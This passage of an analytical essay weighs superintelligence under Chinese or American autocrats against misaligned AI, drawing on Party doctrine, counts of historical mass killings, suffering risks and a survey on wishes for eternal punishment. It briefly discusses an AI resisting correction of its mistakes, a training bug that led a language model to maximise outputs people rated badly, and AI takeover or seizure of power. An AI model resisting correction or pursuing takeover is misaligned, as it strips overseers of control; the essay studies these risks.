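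Of these five, only China could plausibly build a superintelligence first. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it the only country besides the United States with well-resourced, highly talented labs trying to reach the frontier, and puts American systems at least several months ahead. Anthropic isn't neutral, since it competes with Chinese labs and wants tighter controls on the chips they can buy. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou 周, 2026), a Chinese commentary, describes a narrowing gap and notes that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, placed fourth of 189 in one independent ranking.

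The UAE has money and large data centres, but it depends on American chips. Russia, Iran and North Korea would probably have to steal a leading model, and would then need enough computing power to run it. Fanatics could also come to power in a country that already leads in AI, and they could do so quickly. The Nazi party, for example, was founded less than 25 years before the Holocaust.

### What the Chinese Communist Party says it wants

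The constitution of the Communist Party of China calls communism the Party's "highest ideal and ultimate goal" and requires members to be ready to make any personal sacrifice for it (Communist Party of China, 2023). The Party also commits itself to opposing "bourgeois liberalization", its term for moves towards Western-style politics, and expects some class struggle to continue for a long time.

Other passages are much more pragmatic. The Party is to judge its work by whether it develops production, strengthens the country and raises living standards. Class struggle is no longer the main problem, and religious believers are welcome to contribute to development. Members who disagree with a decision may put their reservations on record as long as they carry it out. The fanaticism essay's guess is that only 5 to 25 per cent of members are true believers and that most joined for their careers.

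Abroad, the Party says it wants a "community with a shared future for mankind". Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, told a conference in Shanghai that countries should promote AI for the good of humanity. In November, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) warned in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, that AI might develop goals humans did not expect and threaten human survival. Qing Yuan wants humanity's common values to shape AI, and humans to keep control of it. Qing Yuan also objects to countries that impose a single standard of values on others, and contrasts a Western focus on individual rights with a balance between individual and public interests.

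jacquesthibs (2026) writes in *Trump on superintelligence* that some readers may take the *Qiushi* essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese AI companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. The Party may not have decided what it would do with superintelligence.

These statements are weak evidence of how the Party would act if it had no rivals, because it gives up little by promising not to interfere abroad while other countries can resist. Hong Kong is a better test, because Beijing had far more power there. The Party's constitution promises to implement "One Country, Two Systems" faithfully, but in 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on the city, and the authorities have since jailed many opposition politicians.

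### OscarD's case for a comfortable but disappointing future

OscarD judged a Party-led future mainly by how well people's lives would go, and accepted that anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake would see it as considerably worse. OscarD claimed no special expertise on China.

The essay first considers the persecution of minorities such as Uyghurs and Tibetans. OscarD expected most people in a Party-led future to be culturally Han Chinese, because the state would assimilate minorities, perhaps brutally, or leave them out of space settlement and the creation of digital minds. Among trillions of future people, today's persecution would then account for little of the total. The arithmetic is fine, but the persecution is also evidence of how the rulers might treat other unpopular groups, which could include digital minds. One commenter pointed out that minorities who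 conform can benefit, for example by receiving extra points in university entrance exams. That suggests the Party objects more to separatism than to ethnicity, which is somewhat reassuring for groups that are willing to conform.

OscarD also hoped that rulers who were secure in power would repress less, but conceded that entrenched authoritarian regimes have rarely done so and that free speech is worth less if it can't change anything.

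Central planning has usually produced less innovation than markets, but OscarD thought a superintelligence might plan an economy well enough to compete with them. It should at least avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward. OscarD later acknowledged that the future economy might be so much more complicated that markets would still be useful. Wei Dai expected information processing to still be distributed, but among copies of one AI with the same values, so the economy would not preserve a variety of outlooks.

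These arguments led OscarD to expect fairly high average welfare. Present-day surveys provide little evidence either way. A commenter noted that China ranked 68th of 147 countries in the World Happiness Report, below Taiwan and South Korea. China ranked first in a 2023 Ipsos survey, but that survey was conducted online and probably missed many of the rural poor.

The pessimistic half of the essay is about moral progress. OscarD had the impression that most of the recent expansion of moral concern to women, minorities, animals and future people began in the West, and that Western countries are more likely to extend it to animals and digital minds. If the best future looks very different from today, a society where people can argue for strange ideas has a better chance of finding it. Taiwan shares much of China's heritage but is far more liberal, so OscarD blamed the Party's system rather than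 "Chinese values". OscarD therefore concluded that a future under that system would miss most of its potential value.

The evidence for this half is thin. OscarD admitted that the comparison of moral philosophy in China and the West was mostly an impression, and that America's factory farms are awful too. A commenter suggested that China might switch more readily to meat substitutes if they became cheaper, because meat substitutes are less of a political issue there. I find the point about open argument more convincing than the one about where past ideas came from, because a superintelligence could read every moral philosopher in every language, but its rulers would still have to let it tell them they were wrong.

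### Replies about equality, change and tradition

One commenter argued that a party that is at least nominally communist would be more likely to share the wealth from AI than the owners of American AI companies would, but admitted that the party might keep the wealth for itself.

The Party's statements only partly support this reply. Xi (2022), in *Making Solid Progress Toward Common Prosperity*, says that prosperity must be for everyone but rejects "rigid egalitarianism". He says that even when China is richer, it must avoid "the idleness-breeding trap of welfarism". China Daily (2021) likewise wrote that common prosperity does not mean a welfare state. Superintelligence would remove some of Xi's reasons for limiting welfare, since the state could afford almost anything and idleness would no longer hurt production. But it would also remove some of his reasons for sharing wealth. He says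 that common prosperity strengthens the Party's hold on power and improves workers' skills, and a Party with a loyal superintelligence would not need common prosperity for either purpose.

The doctrine is ambiguous. The Party's constitution makes "distribution according to work" the main rule for now, which would be terrible for people whose work had become worthless. It also says that China will reach communism only when socialism is highly advanced, and that this will take a very long time. An AI aligned to the doctrine might conclude that superintelligence had made communism possible sooner, and that the state should now give people what they need.

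Another commenter complained that OscarD treated today's Party values as permanent. The Party's constitution lists a new guiding theory for each leader since Mao and presents each as a continuation of what came before, so leaders can make large changes without admitting that the Party was wrong. OscarD replied that superintelligence might lock in the current values.

Others defended Chinese moral thought. Mohism dates from the fifth century BCE, long before utilitarianism. Mohists judged actions by whether they benefited everyone and taught that people should care impartially about others. Party writers have sometimes presented Mohism as a forerunner of Marxism, itself a Western import. So a Chinese ruler who wanted to think carefully about ethics would have plenty of Chinese material to draw on. One commenter thought the main question was whether he would want to, because if power is concentrated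 anyway, the outcome depends on how the leaders decide what to value.

### Would an American-led future be free?

OscarD's preference for American leadership partly depends on America remaining a liberal democracy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, doubts that it would. When the fanaticism essay said this was "not guaranteed", he commented that the phrase massively understated the problem. He thinks an American superintelligence would by default answer to a company's chief executive or board, making the country an oligarchy or a dictatorship. He thinks the government may well take some control before the AI is clever enough to help the company prevent that. Government control could protect democracy or hand the AI to a president who wanted to stay in office.

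*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* describes a scenario in which DARPA, a US military research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the project decides to seize power. The superintelligence could defeat the army if the president sent it, and the project could ignore any law Congress passed. Democracy would survive only if the project head allowed it or the AI refused to help. Building an AI that would refuse is also risky, because it may resist attempts to fix its mistakes too.

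A commenter thought this exaggerated because many companies and countries are competing, so nobody may get a decisive lead. The commenter also argued that insiders leak secrets and sabotage illegitimate plans, and that overwhelming military strength did not let the United States govern Afghanistan or Iraq. The point about competition seems the strongest to me, because the others assume that whoever is in charge still needs people's cooperation, and a superintelligence could make most people unnecessary. Control of AI is already in dispute. Zhou cites the Treasury secretary's push for leading AI companies to put about 5 per cent of their shares into a government-chosen vehicle, and the Pentagon's labelling of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

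How much this narrows the gap between the two countries depends on how likely each is to end up free. Suppose a free future scores 0.5 and an autocratic one 0.1, whichever country it comes from. The gap is then 0.4 times the difference between the two countries' chances of ending up free. If America were certain to be free and China certain not to be, the gap would be 0.4. If America's chance were 50 per cent and China's 10 per cent, it would be 0.16. If America's chance were only 20 per cent and China's still 10 per cent, it would be 0.04, a tenth of the original gap.

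An American dictatorship might also be worse than rule by the Chinese Communist Party, because its founder would have had to break the law and betray colleagues to take power, while a Chinese leader can inherit his position. If an American dictatorship scored 0.05 instead of 0.1, the gap in the last example would disappear. One commenter on OscarD's essay expected American-led futures to vary more, which would make both the best and the worst outcomes more likely. Survey data on support for eternal punishment, however, count slightly against China.

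America has advantages while the outcome is still open. Commenters on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* pointed to its courts, free press and elections, which give the public several chances to change course as AI transforms the economy. They also said that the heads of some American labs have described in detail how they hope to share the benefits, though this could be posturing. Foreigners can't vote in either country, but one American commenter said that "America First" is at least controversial among American intellectuals, while people he had met in China were usually puzzled that a country would put anyone else first.

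## What past state atrocities show

A government's treatment of people in its power is usually better evidence about it than its constitution is. Governments and armed movements have killed hundreds of millions of people since 1800, for reasons that historians can partly reconstruct. Some of those reasons would not apply to an autocrat with an aligned superintelligence, so it matters which ones caused most of the deaths.

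### A count of mass killings

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. Together they killed about 266 million, and the ten worst account for 181 million, or 68 per cent. The essay names fanatical ideology as a major cause of eight of those ten, including the Taiping Rebellion, in which a self-proclaimed messiah waged a holy war in nineteenth-century China. The two exceptions are the First World War and Leopold II's rule in the Congo.

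The essay then sorts the larger events, which caused 253 million deaths in total, by regime and by motive. Totalitarian regimes account for 60 per cent of the deaths, other authoritarian regimes for 30 per cent and democracies for less than 3 per cent. Fanatics under any kind of government, or none, account for 69 per cent and non-fanatics for 16 per cent. The remaining 15 per cent are presumably mixed or unclear cases. Nearly four fifths of the deaths caused by fanatics occurred under totalitarian regimes, so it is hard to tell from the figures whether the beliefs or the system contributed more. The essay argues that the beliefs came first, since Hitler, Lenin and Mao all held theirs years before they took power.

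These figures depend heavily on judgement, and the people who compiled them say they are not historians. They split the Second World War into three events. In three nineteenth-century cases, they counted deaths from disease and hunger because the records were too poor to separate them out. They included the Soviet famine in Ukraine in 1932–33 because they think Stalin deliberately made it worse, but left out famines they think nobody intended, including the one that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward (about 30 million deaths) and those in British India (25 to 30 million).

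They leave out accidental deaths because deliberate killing reveals what the killers wanted. Technology has already reduced deaths from hunger and infection, and they expect the future to depend more and more on what powerful people want. Excluding accidental deaths makes sense for predicting how a ruler with a superintelligence would behave, but it makes the figures a poor measure of how much harm each kind of government has done.

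Adding the famines back changes the totalitarian and fanatical shares only slightly. If we attribute the Great Leap to a fanatical totalitarian regime and the Indian famines to a non-fanatical democracy, the totalitarian share becomes about 59 per cent and the fanatical share about 66 per cent. The democracies' share rises to about 11 per cent, but "democracy" is a doubtful label for the government that ruled India, since Indians had no vote in the British Parliament.

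### Colonial rule and conquest

Starting the count in 1800 also leaves out most of the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, which killed more than 15 million people each, and much of the European conquest of the Americas. The commenter who raised the Mongol conquests as a counterexample thinks those conquests and Western colonialism were the worst atrocities in history. In the commenter's view, both happened because one side was far stronger than the other, ideology is often just an excuse, and the best protection is ensuring that people can fight back.

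One reply to this critic was that wars are more common between equals, and that the years when the United States was most dominant, about 1990 to 2015, were unusually peaceful. I think this answers only part of the objection. A dominant power may fight fewer wars and still do terrible things to people who can't resist, as European settlers did. But dominant powers have behaved very differently from one another, so their values must matter too.

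Another critic, from Indonesia, brought up the massacres of 1965–66, when the army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people as suspected communists, with American encouragement. The reply was that the anti-communism behind the killings was itself fanatical. That may be true, but the argument risks being circular, because if any hatred that accompanies a massacre counts as fanaticism, nearly all massacres will count as the work of fanatics.

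### Rummel's higher totals

The political scientist Rudolph Rummel made an older and much larger count. He coined the word "democide" for governments' intentional killing of unarmed people, including through deliberate famine and reckless treatment of prisoners. According to the genocide scholar Barbara Harff, he first estimated 169 million deaths between 1900 and 1986. He later raised the total to 262 million, after increasing his figure for colonial killings and deciding that the Great Leap famine was intentional.

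R.J. Rummel's death tolls for individual leaders, listed in *The 20th century’s Bloodiest “Megamurderers” according to Prof. R.J. Rummel* (2018), often differ greatly from historians' estimates. In ChinaFile's *Who Killed More*, the journalist Ian Johnson gives his own estimate for Mao and cites the historian Timothy Snyder's for Hitler and Stalin.

| Leader | Rummel | Estimates in ChinaFile |
|---|---|---|
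| Stalin | Over 42 million | 6 to 9 million |
| Hitler | Nearly 21 million | 11 to 12 million, excluding combatants |
| Mao | Nearly 38 million, later over 70 million | About 42.5 million, of whom 40 million died in the famine |

Johnson says historians disregard Rummel's work on China as polemical. Harff is more sympathetic, because killers seldom keep accurate records and Rummel reported ranges, but she thinks he nearly always favoured the highest guesses. Even careful estimates vary widely. Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, puts deaths in mass killings since 1900 at 80 million to 200 million.

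Rummel concluded that "power kills, and absolute power kills absolutely". If he was right, an autocrat with a superintelligence would be among the most dangerous rulers possible. Harff answers that power permits mass murder but is not its root cause. Saudi Arabia is one of the world's most authoritarian states, yet its executions number only in the hundreds. In democratic Sri Lanka, government forces killed between 13,000 and 30,000 members and suspected supporters of a rebel movement in 1989–90. To predict what a ruler would do with more power, we need to know why past rulers killed.

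### Error and the Great Leap Forward

Mass deaths under past governments had at least four causes. Rulers made mistakes, wanted other people's land or labour, feared losing power, or hated their victims and wanted to punish them. Most atrocities had more than one cause, but a different one stands out in each of the four cases below.

Mistakes caused much of the harm in the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt from 1958 to make China an industrial power within a few years. Local officials reported impossibly large harvests to please their superiors. In one year, according to EBSCO, the government announced 375 million tons of grain when farmers had grown only about 200 million. The state then demanded grain as if the reports were true. A demand for 30 per cent of the announced harvest, for instance, would have taken about 56 per cent of the real one. Officials seized seed grain to meet their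 targets, and had farmers melt down their tools to make steel, which proved useless.

*Great Leap into Famine* (Ó Gráda, 2011) reports that specialist demographers had estimated between 18 million and 32.5 million deaths from the Great Leap Forward famine in China. The journalist Yang Jisheng later estimated 35 million and the historian Frank Dikötter 45 million. Much of the gap comes from assumptions about how many people would have died anyway. Dikötter assumed a normal death rate of 10 per thousand, which Ó Gráda considers implausibly low for such a poor country. China had about 650 million people, so assuming 15 per thousand would lower the estimate by 13 million over four years. The political scientist James C. Scott, writing in the London Review of Books, thought Dikötter's figure was higher than most experts' but "not preposterous".

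A superintelligence could count the harvest correctly and would probably make food so plentiful that a bad farming policy no longer killed anyone. Ó Gráda stresses how much poverty mattered. By one set of estimates, China had the lowest income per person of about 70 countries in 1957, and he thinks the same policies would have killed far fewer people in a country twice as rich.

But the famine was not purely a mistake. Johnson argues that Mao knew early enough that people were starving and kept going because retreating would have threatened his power, but Ó Gráda finds it plausible that leaders in Beijing took a long time to grasp the scale of the disaster. Officials also beat villagers to death for hiding food. Dikötter estimates, in a passage quoted in the review *Frank Dikötter, Mao’s Great Famine*, that 6 to 8 per cent of the victims died by torture or summary killing, though Ó Gráda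 calls his numbers for such deaths weakly supported guesses. Better information would have saved most of the victims if Mao had been misled, but far fewer if he already knew and didn't care enough to stop.

### Greed and the Congo Free State

Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as his own possession from 1885 to 1908. Roes (2010), in *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo*, describes a state that had little money and a king who wanted the state to pay for his ambitions. The state used forced labour to raise revenue, especially once world demand for rubber grew. In one company's territory, every man had to deliver four kilos of dry rubber a fortnight, and armed sentries flogged, imprisoned or shot those who fell behind. Elsewhere, soldiers took hostages and burned villages. By about 1900, the state's deficit had become a large surplus.

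Nobody knows how many people died in the Congo. Some historians think it lost about half its population, which would mean millions of deaths, and Adam Hochschild's popular history *King Leopold's Ghost* puts the loss at about 10 million. Others consider the population data too poor to support any total. Sleeping sickness and smallpox killed many people, but the colonial state's transport routes spread these diseases, and forced labour left people too exhausted and hungry to survive them.

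Herd points out that a ruler with a superintelligence would not need anyone's labour. Superintelligence could also end the reckless delegation that made the Congo so violent. Roes objects to explaining all of that violence by Leopold's character, since company agents, soldiers and local allies had their own reasons for using it. A ruler with obedient machines would not need such people, but everything would then depend on his orders.

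Abundance may not end exploitation, though. People in rich countries could easily afford to treat farm animals well, yet most still buy cheap meat from factory farms because they care too little about the animals to pay more, not because they hate them. A ruler might be equally indifferent to digital minds. If the machines that replaced human workers could suffer, they would be new victims of forced labour.

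### Fear and the Great Purge

In 1937 and 1938 Stalin's secret police arrested well over a million people and tortured many of them into confessing to treason they had not committed. Moscow gave each region quotas of people to shoot or imprison, and local police chiefs asked for higher ones. The police recorded about 680,000 executions. The economist Michael Ellman, in *Soviet Repression Statistics* (2002), estimated that between 950,000 and 1.2 million people died, including deaths in custody.

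The historian Oleg Khlevniuk argues that Stalin expected a war and wanted to destroy anyone who might help the enemy from inside the country, which would make fear the main cause of the purge. But ordinary fear hardly explains why Stalin shot so many of his own best officers when war was coming. Even the critic who blames most atrocities on unequal power thinks ideology caused this one, because the purge was so useless and self-destructive. The two explanations fit together if, as Leader Maynard argues, ideologies often lead to mass killing by radicalising familiar ideas about security, so that people come to see harmless neighbours as deadly threats.

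A superintelligence could tell a ruler that nearly all of the accused were innocent. If it also made rebellion impossible, he would have little reason to shoot the guilty. This supports the view that rulers with secure power would be less violent, but a ruler would first have to secure that power. Studies that Harff cites find that genocides and political mass killings often follow abrupt changes of power, when new leaders suppress their opponents. They also find that mass killing is most likely in civil wars where a regime faces a major armed challenge. A race to control superintelligence could create both conditions.

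Accurate surveillance could also find more real dissent. Stalin's police had to invent conspiracies because they couldn't read minds. In a 1937 toast, Stalin promised to destroy anyone who threatened the state's unity by his deeds or even his thoughts. A ruler who meant this literally and had an AI good at guessing thoughts might find millions of people who were guilty by his standard.

### Hatred and the Holocaust

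The historian Raul Hilberg estimated that the Nazis and their allies killed 5.1 million Jews, and other historians put the number at around 6 million. The larger totals for Hitler include other groups, such as Soviet prisoners of war whom the Germans starved. Greed played a part, since the Nazis stole their victims' property and used many of them as slaves, but it can't explain why they killed so many people who could have worked for them. In the spring and summer of 1944, when Germany was losing the war and desperately short of labour, they deported more than 400,000 Jews from Hungary in about eight weeks and killed most of them on arrival.

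The hatred also rested on false beliefs. The Nazis thought that a Jewish conspiracy controlled both communism and international finance and had caused Germany's defeat in 1918. An honest superintelligence could refute this, and there is some evidence that argument can weaken such beliefs. Thomas Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, even among firm believers. But the participants had agreed to talk to the AI, and a fanatical dictator might refuse.

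If the hatred survived, superintelligence would make it much more dangerous. In 1943 Danes helped more than 7,000 Jews escape to Sweden after a German official leaked the plan to arrest them. Machines that obeyed only the ruler would not leak plans, help victims escape or let them pass. Foreign armies might not be able to stop such a regime either.

### Why the total can mislead in both directions

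If superintelligence removed error, greed and fear, most autocracies would kill far fewer people than past ones did. Herd relies on this in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, where he blames most deaths under dictators on incompetence. A forecast based on the whole historical death toll would therefore overestimate how many people an ordinary, self-interested ruler would kill.

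The same person may underestimate the harm from a ruler who wants people to suffer. If mismanagement killed ten times as many people as malice did, which is roughly Herd's ratio, removing mismanagement would cut the death toll by about 91 per cent. But if the ruler also became able to do eleven times as much deliberate harm, and did so, the toll would return to where it started. A superintelligence that made the economy a thousand times larger could increase that ability by much more than eleven times.

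The toll of past state atrocities is an average over rulers with very different motives, and superintelligence would probably increase the differences between them. A lazy, greedy king might become harmless, while a fanatic might become worse than anyone in history. So knowing how common hatred is among people likely to control a superintelligence would be more useful than knowing whether Mao killed 30 million people or 45 million.

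### North Korea, Xinjiang and harm without mass death

Death tolls also miss a great deal of suffering. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes only a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades to North Korea's regime, about 0.1 per cent of the 266 million deaths in its dataset. Yet most of the country's 26 million people are extremely poor, nearly half are malnourished, and all live under constant threat of punishment.

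The UN inquiry into North Korea estimated that the state held between 80,000 and 120,000 political prisoners in four large camps. It found that the state used starvation, forced labour, torture, rape and execution there, and sometimes imprisoned whole families for one relative's offence. It concluded that these were crimes against humanity. Fear of losing power explains much of this, and a superintelligence might make the camps unnecessary. But punishing children for what a grandparent did suggests that the state also believes guilt is inherited, and it might keep that belief even if it no longer feared losing power.

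Xinjiang, in western China, shows how technology can make repression more extensive without making it deadlier. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that China had arbitrarily detained Uyghurs and members of other mainly Muslim groups on a large scale, at least between 2017 and 2019, and that this might amount to crimes against humanity. It could not confirm how many people were detained, though in 2018 a UN committee had cited estimates of more than a million. It found former detainees' reports of torture credible. The Chinese government rejects these findings and says that the sites were vocational training centres meant to prevent terrorism, and that all trainees had graduated by the end of 2019.

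The UN office also described a huge surveillance system that used facial recognition, biometric records and phone checks. One leaked list showed people detained for reasons such as wearing a veil, having too many children or applying for a passport. Xinjiang's birth rate fell by about half between 2017 and 2019, and the UN office found credible signs that officials had used coercion to enforce birth limits. None of this would qualify as a mass killing in the essay's dataset.

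Fear of separatism and terrorism seems to have partly motivated the Chinese state's repression in Xinjiang, and a state secure in its power would have less of that fear. But the state also tried to change what people believed and how they lived, and security alone would not remove its motive for doing so.

No ruler in any of these cases had secure power. Stalin, Mao and the Kims all had people around them who might have killed them, so we can't infer from their conduct how they would have behaved without that fear. History is even less useful for predicting how a misaligned AI would rule, because no AI has ever governed a country. Humans have killed hundreds of millions of people, but with no AI governments to compare them with, we can't conclude from this that AI rule would be safer.

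## Futures worse than extinction

The victims of past regimes eventually died, but a superintelligence could keep a prisoner alive for as long as its ruler wished. It could also create new beings who suffer. Many people would consider some of these futures worse than an empty universe. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, compare this to the common belief that some lives are worse than death. They cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom thought it would be worse than death to depend on a feeding tube or be unable to get out of bed.

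Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than has ever existed on Earth. Such a future could still have positive value overall. They cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a billion of these lived in torment, they would outnumber the people alive today by over a million to one, even though nearly everyone else might be happy. Sotala and Gloor distinguish an s-risk from a "net suffering outcome", in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones.

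*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts these risks by cause. Someone may inflict the suffering on purpose, it may be a by-product of something else, or it may occur in nature without anyone intervening. Baumann offers his examples as informed guesses and thinks unforeseen causes could matter more than all of them.

### Suffering inflicted on purpose

An autocrat is more likely than a misaligned AI to be deliberately cruel, for the reasons Davidson gives. Besides sadism and revenge, a ruler might act on retributivism, the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even when their suffering deters nobody. Mild forms of this belief are common.

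The autocrat would also be able to create a world of extreme suffering deliberately. This is probably about as hard as creating a utopia, since both require an AI that aims precisely at what its makers specify. A state that had solved alignment could therefore do either. A badly misaligned AI would most likely pursue goals unrelated to human suffering.

A misaligned AI could still be deliberately cruel. In *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni points out that evolution produced spite in humans and that some ways of training AI might do the same. An AI could also learn vengefulness from human writing.

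If the theocrat's AI changed the world to match his beliefs, it could create a hell without being asked to. Most Christians and Muslims would consider a man-made hell blasphemous, because in their religions only God may condemn people to hell. The danger comes from a ruler who misunderstands his religion or uses it as an excuse for cruelty.

### A survey about eternal punishment

The 2026 essay on ideological fanaticism includes a survey of how many people would want a hell to exist, covering 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. One survey statement was that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Others were that we should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, and that the respondent would create one.

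The researchers kept 1,084 of the respondents. They dropped people who failed either of two attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or gave an impossible age. They also dropped people who clearly contradicted themselves, for example by saying that 80 per cent of people deserve extremely happy lives and 60 per cent deserve unbearable pain forever.

On their main measure, respondents counted as consistently wanting to create a hell only if they agreed with the statement about hell, chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer, and said that at least 1 per cent of all people (about 80 million) deserve unbearable pain forever. Between 11 and 14 per cent of respondents in the US, UK and Pakistan met this standard, as did 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

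The strict measure gives much lower figures. In Pakistan, 51 per cent agreed with the statement about hell, but only 25 per cent also chose "Forever", and fewer than 11 per cent met all three conditions. Only 13 per cent of the Pakistani sample had passed the quality checks.

One critic thought the result came mostly from people teasing the researchers. The critic said that some people in almost any survey choose the strangest answer for fun, and found it suspicious that the figures were so similar in countries as different as the US, the UK and Pakistan. Another reader suspected carelessness, especially in China, where a quarter of the unfiltered sample apparently thought that at least 58 per cent of humanity deserved eternal pain. Among the Chinese respondents who passed the checks, the top quarter gave a figure of 10 per cent or more, but the reader argued that if so many Chinese respondents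 had been careless, the ones who remained were probably less reliable too.

The researchers answered that people clicking at random would rarely meet all three conditions, and that the share of respondents who met them stayed much the same when the researchers removed all the filters. The first point is right. Agreement meant any of the top three points on a seven-point scale, "Forever" was one of eleven options, and nearly any answer about the share of humanity counted, so random clicking would meet all three conditions about 4 per cent of the time (3/7 × 1/11). The reply is much weaker against joking, because somebody who chose the most extreme answers as a joke would easily meet all three.

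The differences between countries are even less certain. The researchers recruited the US and UK samples through one online service and the samples in the other four countries through another. When they tried both services in the US, about 39 per cent of respondents from the first were atheist or agnostic, compared with 14 per cent from the second. Some of the apparent gap between China and the US could therefore come from the use of different services.

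Even a perfect survey of citizens would be weak evidence about rulers, who are not a random sample of the public. The struggle for power may favour callous people, and a party official has different experiences from someone who answers online surveys for money. Agreeing with a sentence is also easier than ordering the torture of 80 million people, and a ruler might recoil when he saw what it involved. But a superintelligence could make the order almost as easy to give as the survey answer, and he might never look at the result. The survey is some evidence that the wish for eternal punishment isn't confined to a few sadists, but it doesn't show that a Chinese leader has a one in five chance of wanting a hell.

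### Suffering as a by-product

Factory farming is the closest existing comparison. It continues because people care too little about the animals to pay more for meat. According to DiGiovanni, the number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from about 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. Baumann still doesn't count factory farming as an s-risk, because an s-risk would have to involve several orders of magnitude more suffering.

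Digital minds could make that possible. A superintelligence might create vast numbers of them to run factories, design machines or settle other planets. Pain helps animals avoid damage and learn from mistakes, so an AI might find that workers with something like pain perform better. Sotala and Gloor also mention a theory that joy makes people explore and build skills and friendships, while fear and disgust prompt specific reactions. If that is right, an AI that wanted narrow, obedient workers might give them fear and disgust but not joy.

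Simulations are another possible source of suffering. To predict how people or aliens would behave, an AI might model them in so much detail that the models became conscious. If it simulated the evolution of life on another planet, it might recreate hundreds of millions of years of hunger and disease. People might also want games full of conscious characters, and a popular war game could have thousands of victims for every player.

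It is uncertain whether any of these beings would feel anything. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, an AI could probably build most of its workers without it. But if very simple programs can suffer, an AI that ignored the issue might accidentally create enormous numbers that do.

An autocrat has somewhat more reason than an indifferent AI to care whether digital workers suffer. He knows what pain is like, and he might recognise it in a digital mind that resembled a person. Suppose that preventing the workers from feeling pain would reduce output by 1 per cent. An AI that cared only about output would not accept that loss, but a ruler with slight concern for the workers probably would, especially if he already had more than he could use.

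Sotala and Gloor discuss a writer who says that people are "not evil, just lazy" and give up cruel practices when something better comes along. Machines reduced the demand for slaves, for example, and meat grown from cells might reduce the demand for factory farming. But a painless alternative would help only if it were cheaper or the ruler cared enough to pay for it, and he might not even believe that digital minds were conscious. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that aligning powerful AI with society's present values could lock in such neglect.

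A ruler might also want human-like servants, cruel games or copies of his enemies, all of which would be worthless to an AI that wanted paperclips. A human ruler therefore seems more likely to want human-like minds around, while a misaligned AI seems more likely to ignore the suffering of its workers. Which of them would cause more suffering depends largely on how easily useful machines can suffer, which is unknown.

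### Suffering in nature

Wild animals already suffer from hunger, disease and predators. If life were common on other planets and nobody helped, astronomical numbers of animals might suffer in the same ways. Baumann worries less about this than about the other kinds of s-risk, because we have found no life elsewhere and have little reason to expect a new source of natural suffering on such a scale.

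An autocrat who settled other planets could increase wild animal suffering as a by-product, by filling those planets with wildlife as many people who love nature might wish to. An AI whose goals required raw materials would be more likely to destroy the wildlife on Earth. If we count only the suffering of wild animals, the AI takeover might be the better outcome, but most people would not consider the destruction of all life on Earth a benefit.

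### Threats between powerful agents

Conflict can cause suffering that neither side wants. For example, Alice might threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob pays her. If he pays, he shows that threats work, and if he refuses, she might carry out the threat so that people will believe the next one.

Such threats can benefit the agent making them even if they usually fail. Suppose Alice gains 10 units when a threat works and loses 1 unit carrying it out when it doesn't. If a tenth of her threats succeed, she gains an average of 0.1 units per threat (0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1), even though she carries out nine in ten of them. Even two very intelligent agents could fail to reach a deal, because they may misjudge each other's determination or disagree about what is fair.

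Threats like these arise only in a divided world, where an autocrat could use his own subjects as hostages against free countries that cared about them. An AI indifferent to people could make similar threats, even though threats to hurt people would not work on it.

DiGiovanni describes research on reducing this danger. One idea is to give an AI a "surrogate goal", which is to protect something harmless to lose as if it mattered as much as what its makers really value. For instance, the AI might treat the burning of a worthless painting as though it were mass torture. A rival would then gain as much by threatening the painting as by threatening torture, and if negotiations failed, only the painting would burn. This works only if the rival understands the arrangement and the AI responds to both threats in the same way. Either an autocrat or a democracy could use it.

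### Nearly aligned AI

An AI that almost shares human values could be more dangerous in some ways than one that ignores them. The website Reducing Suffering gives the extreme example of an AI with a perfect measure of everything humans value, except that an error reverses the measure's sign. The AI would then create whatever people consider worst. This error could not happen in an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips, because that goal does not involve human values.

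Something similar happened on a small scale when, according to DiGiovanni, a bug in OpenAI's training made a language model produce as many outputs that people rated badly as possible, instead of avoiding them. Developers could guard against such a simple error with independent checks, but a less obvious mistake might be harder to catch. For example, an AI told to fill the galaxy with happy minds might misunderstand happiness and create minds with severe depression. It would cause far less suffering per mind than the reversed AI, but it might create a great many minds.

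On this view, the risk of a near miss is low if nobody tries to align AI, rises as alignment improves, and falls again as it nears perfection. Nobody knows where we are on that curve. A misaligned takeover could begin as an autocrat's alignment project, if a state tried to make an AI serve its ruler's idea of a good society and narrowly failed. An AI built only to follow orders might be somewhat safer in this respect, since its goal wouldn't include a measure of human happiness that its builders could get wrong.

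But a near miss in alignment isn't always worse than a complete failure. An AI with slightly wrong values might still refuse to create the worst kinds of agony, while an indifferent one might simulate them whenever it was useful. Reducing Suffering leaves open which of the two would cause more suffering overall. DiGiovanni doubts that more alignment research reliably reduces s-risks, partly because it could give a malevolent ruler control of a powerful AI.

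### How small probabilities can decide the comparison

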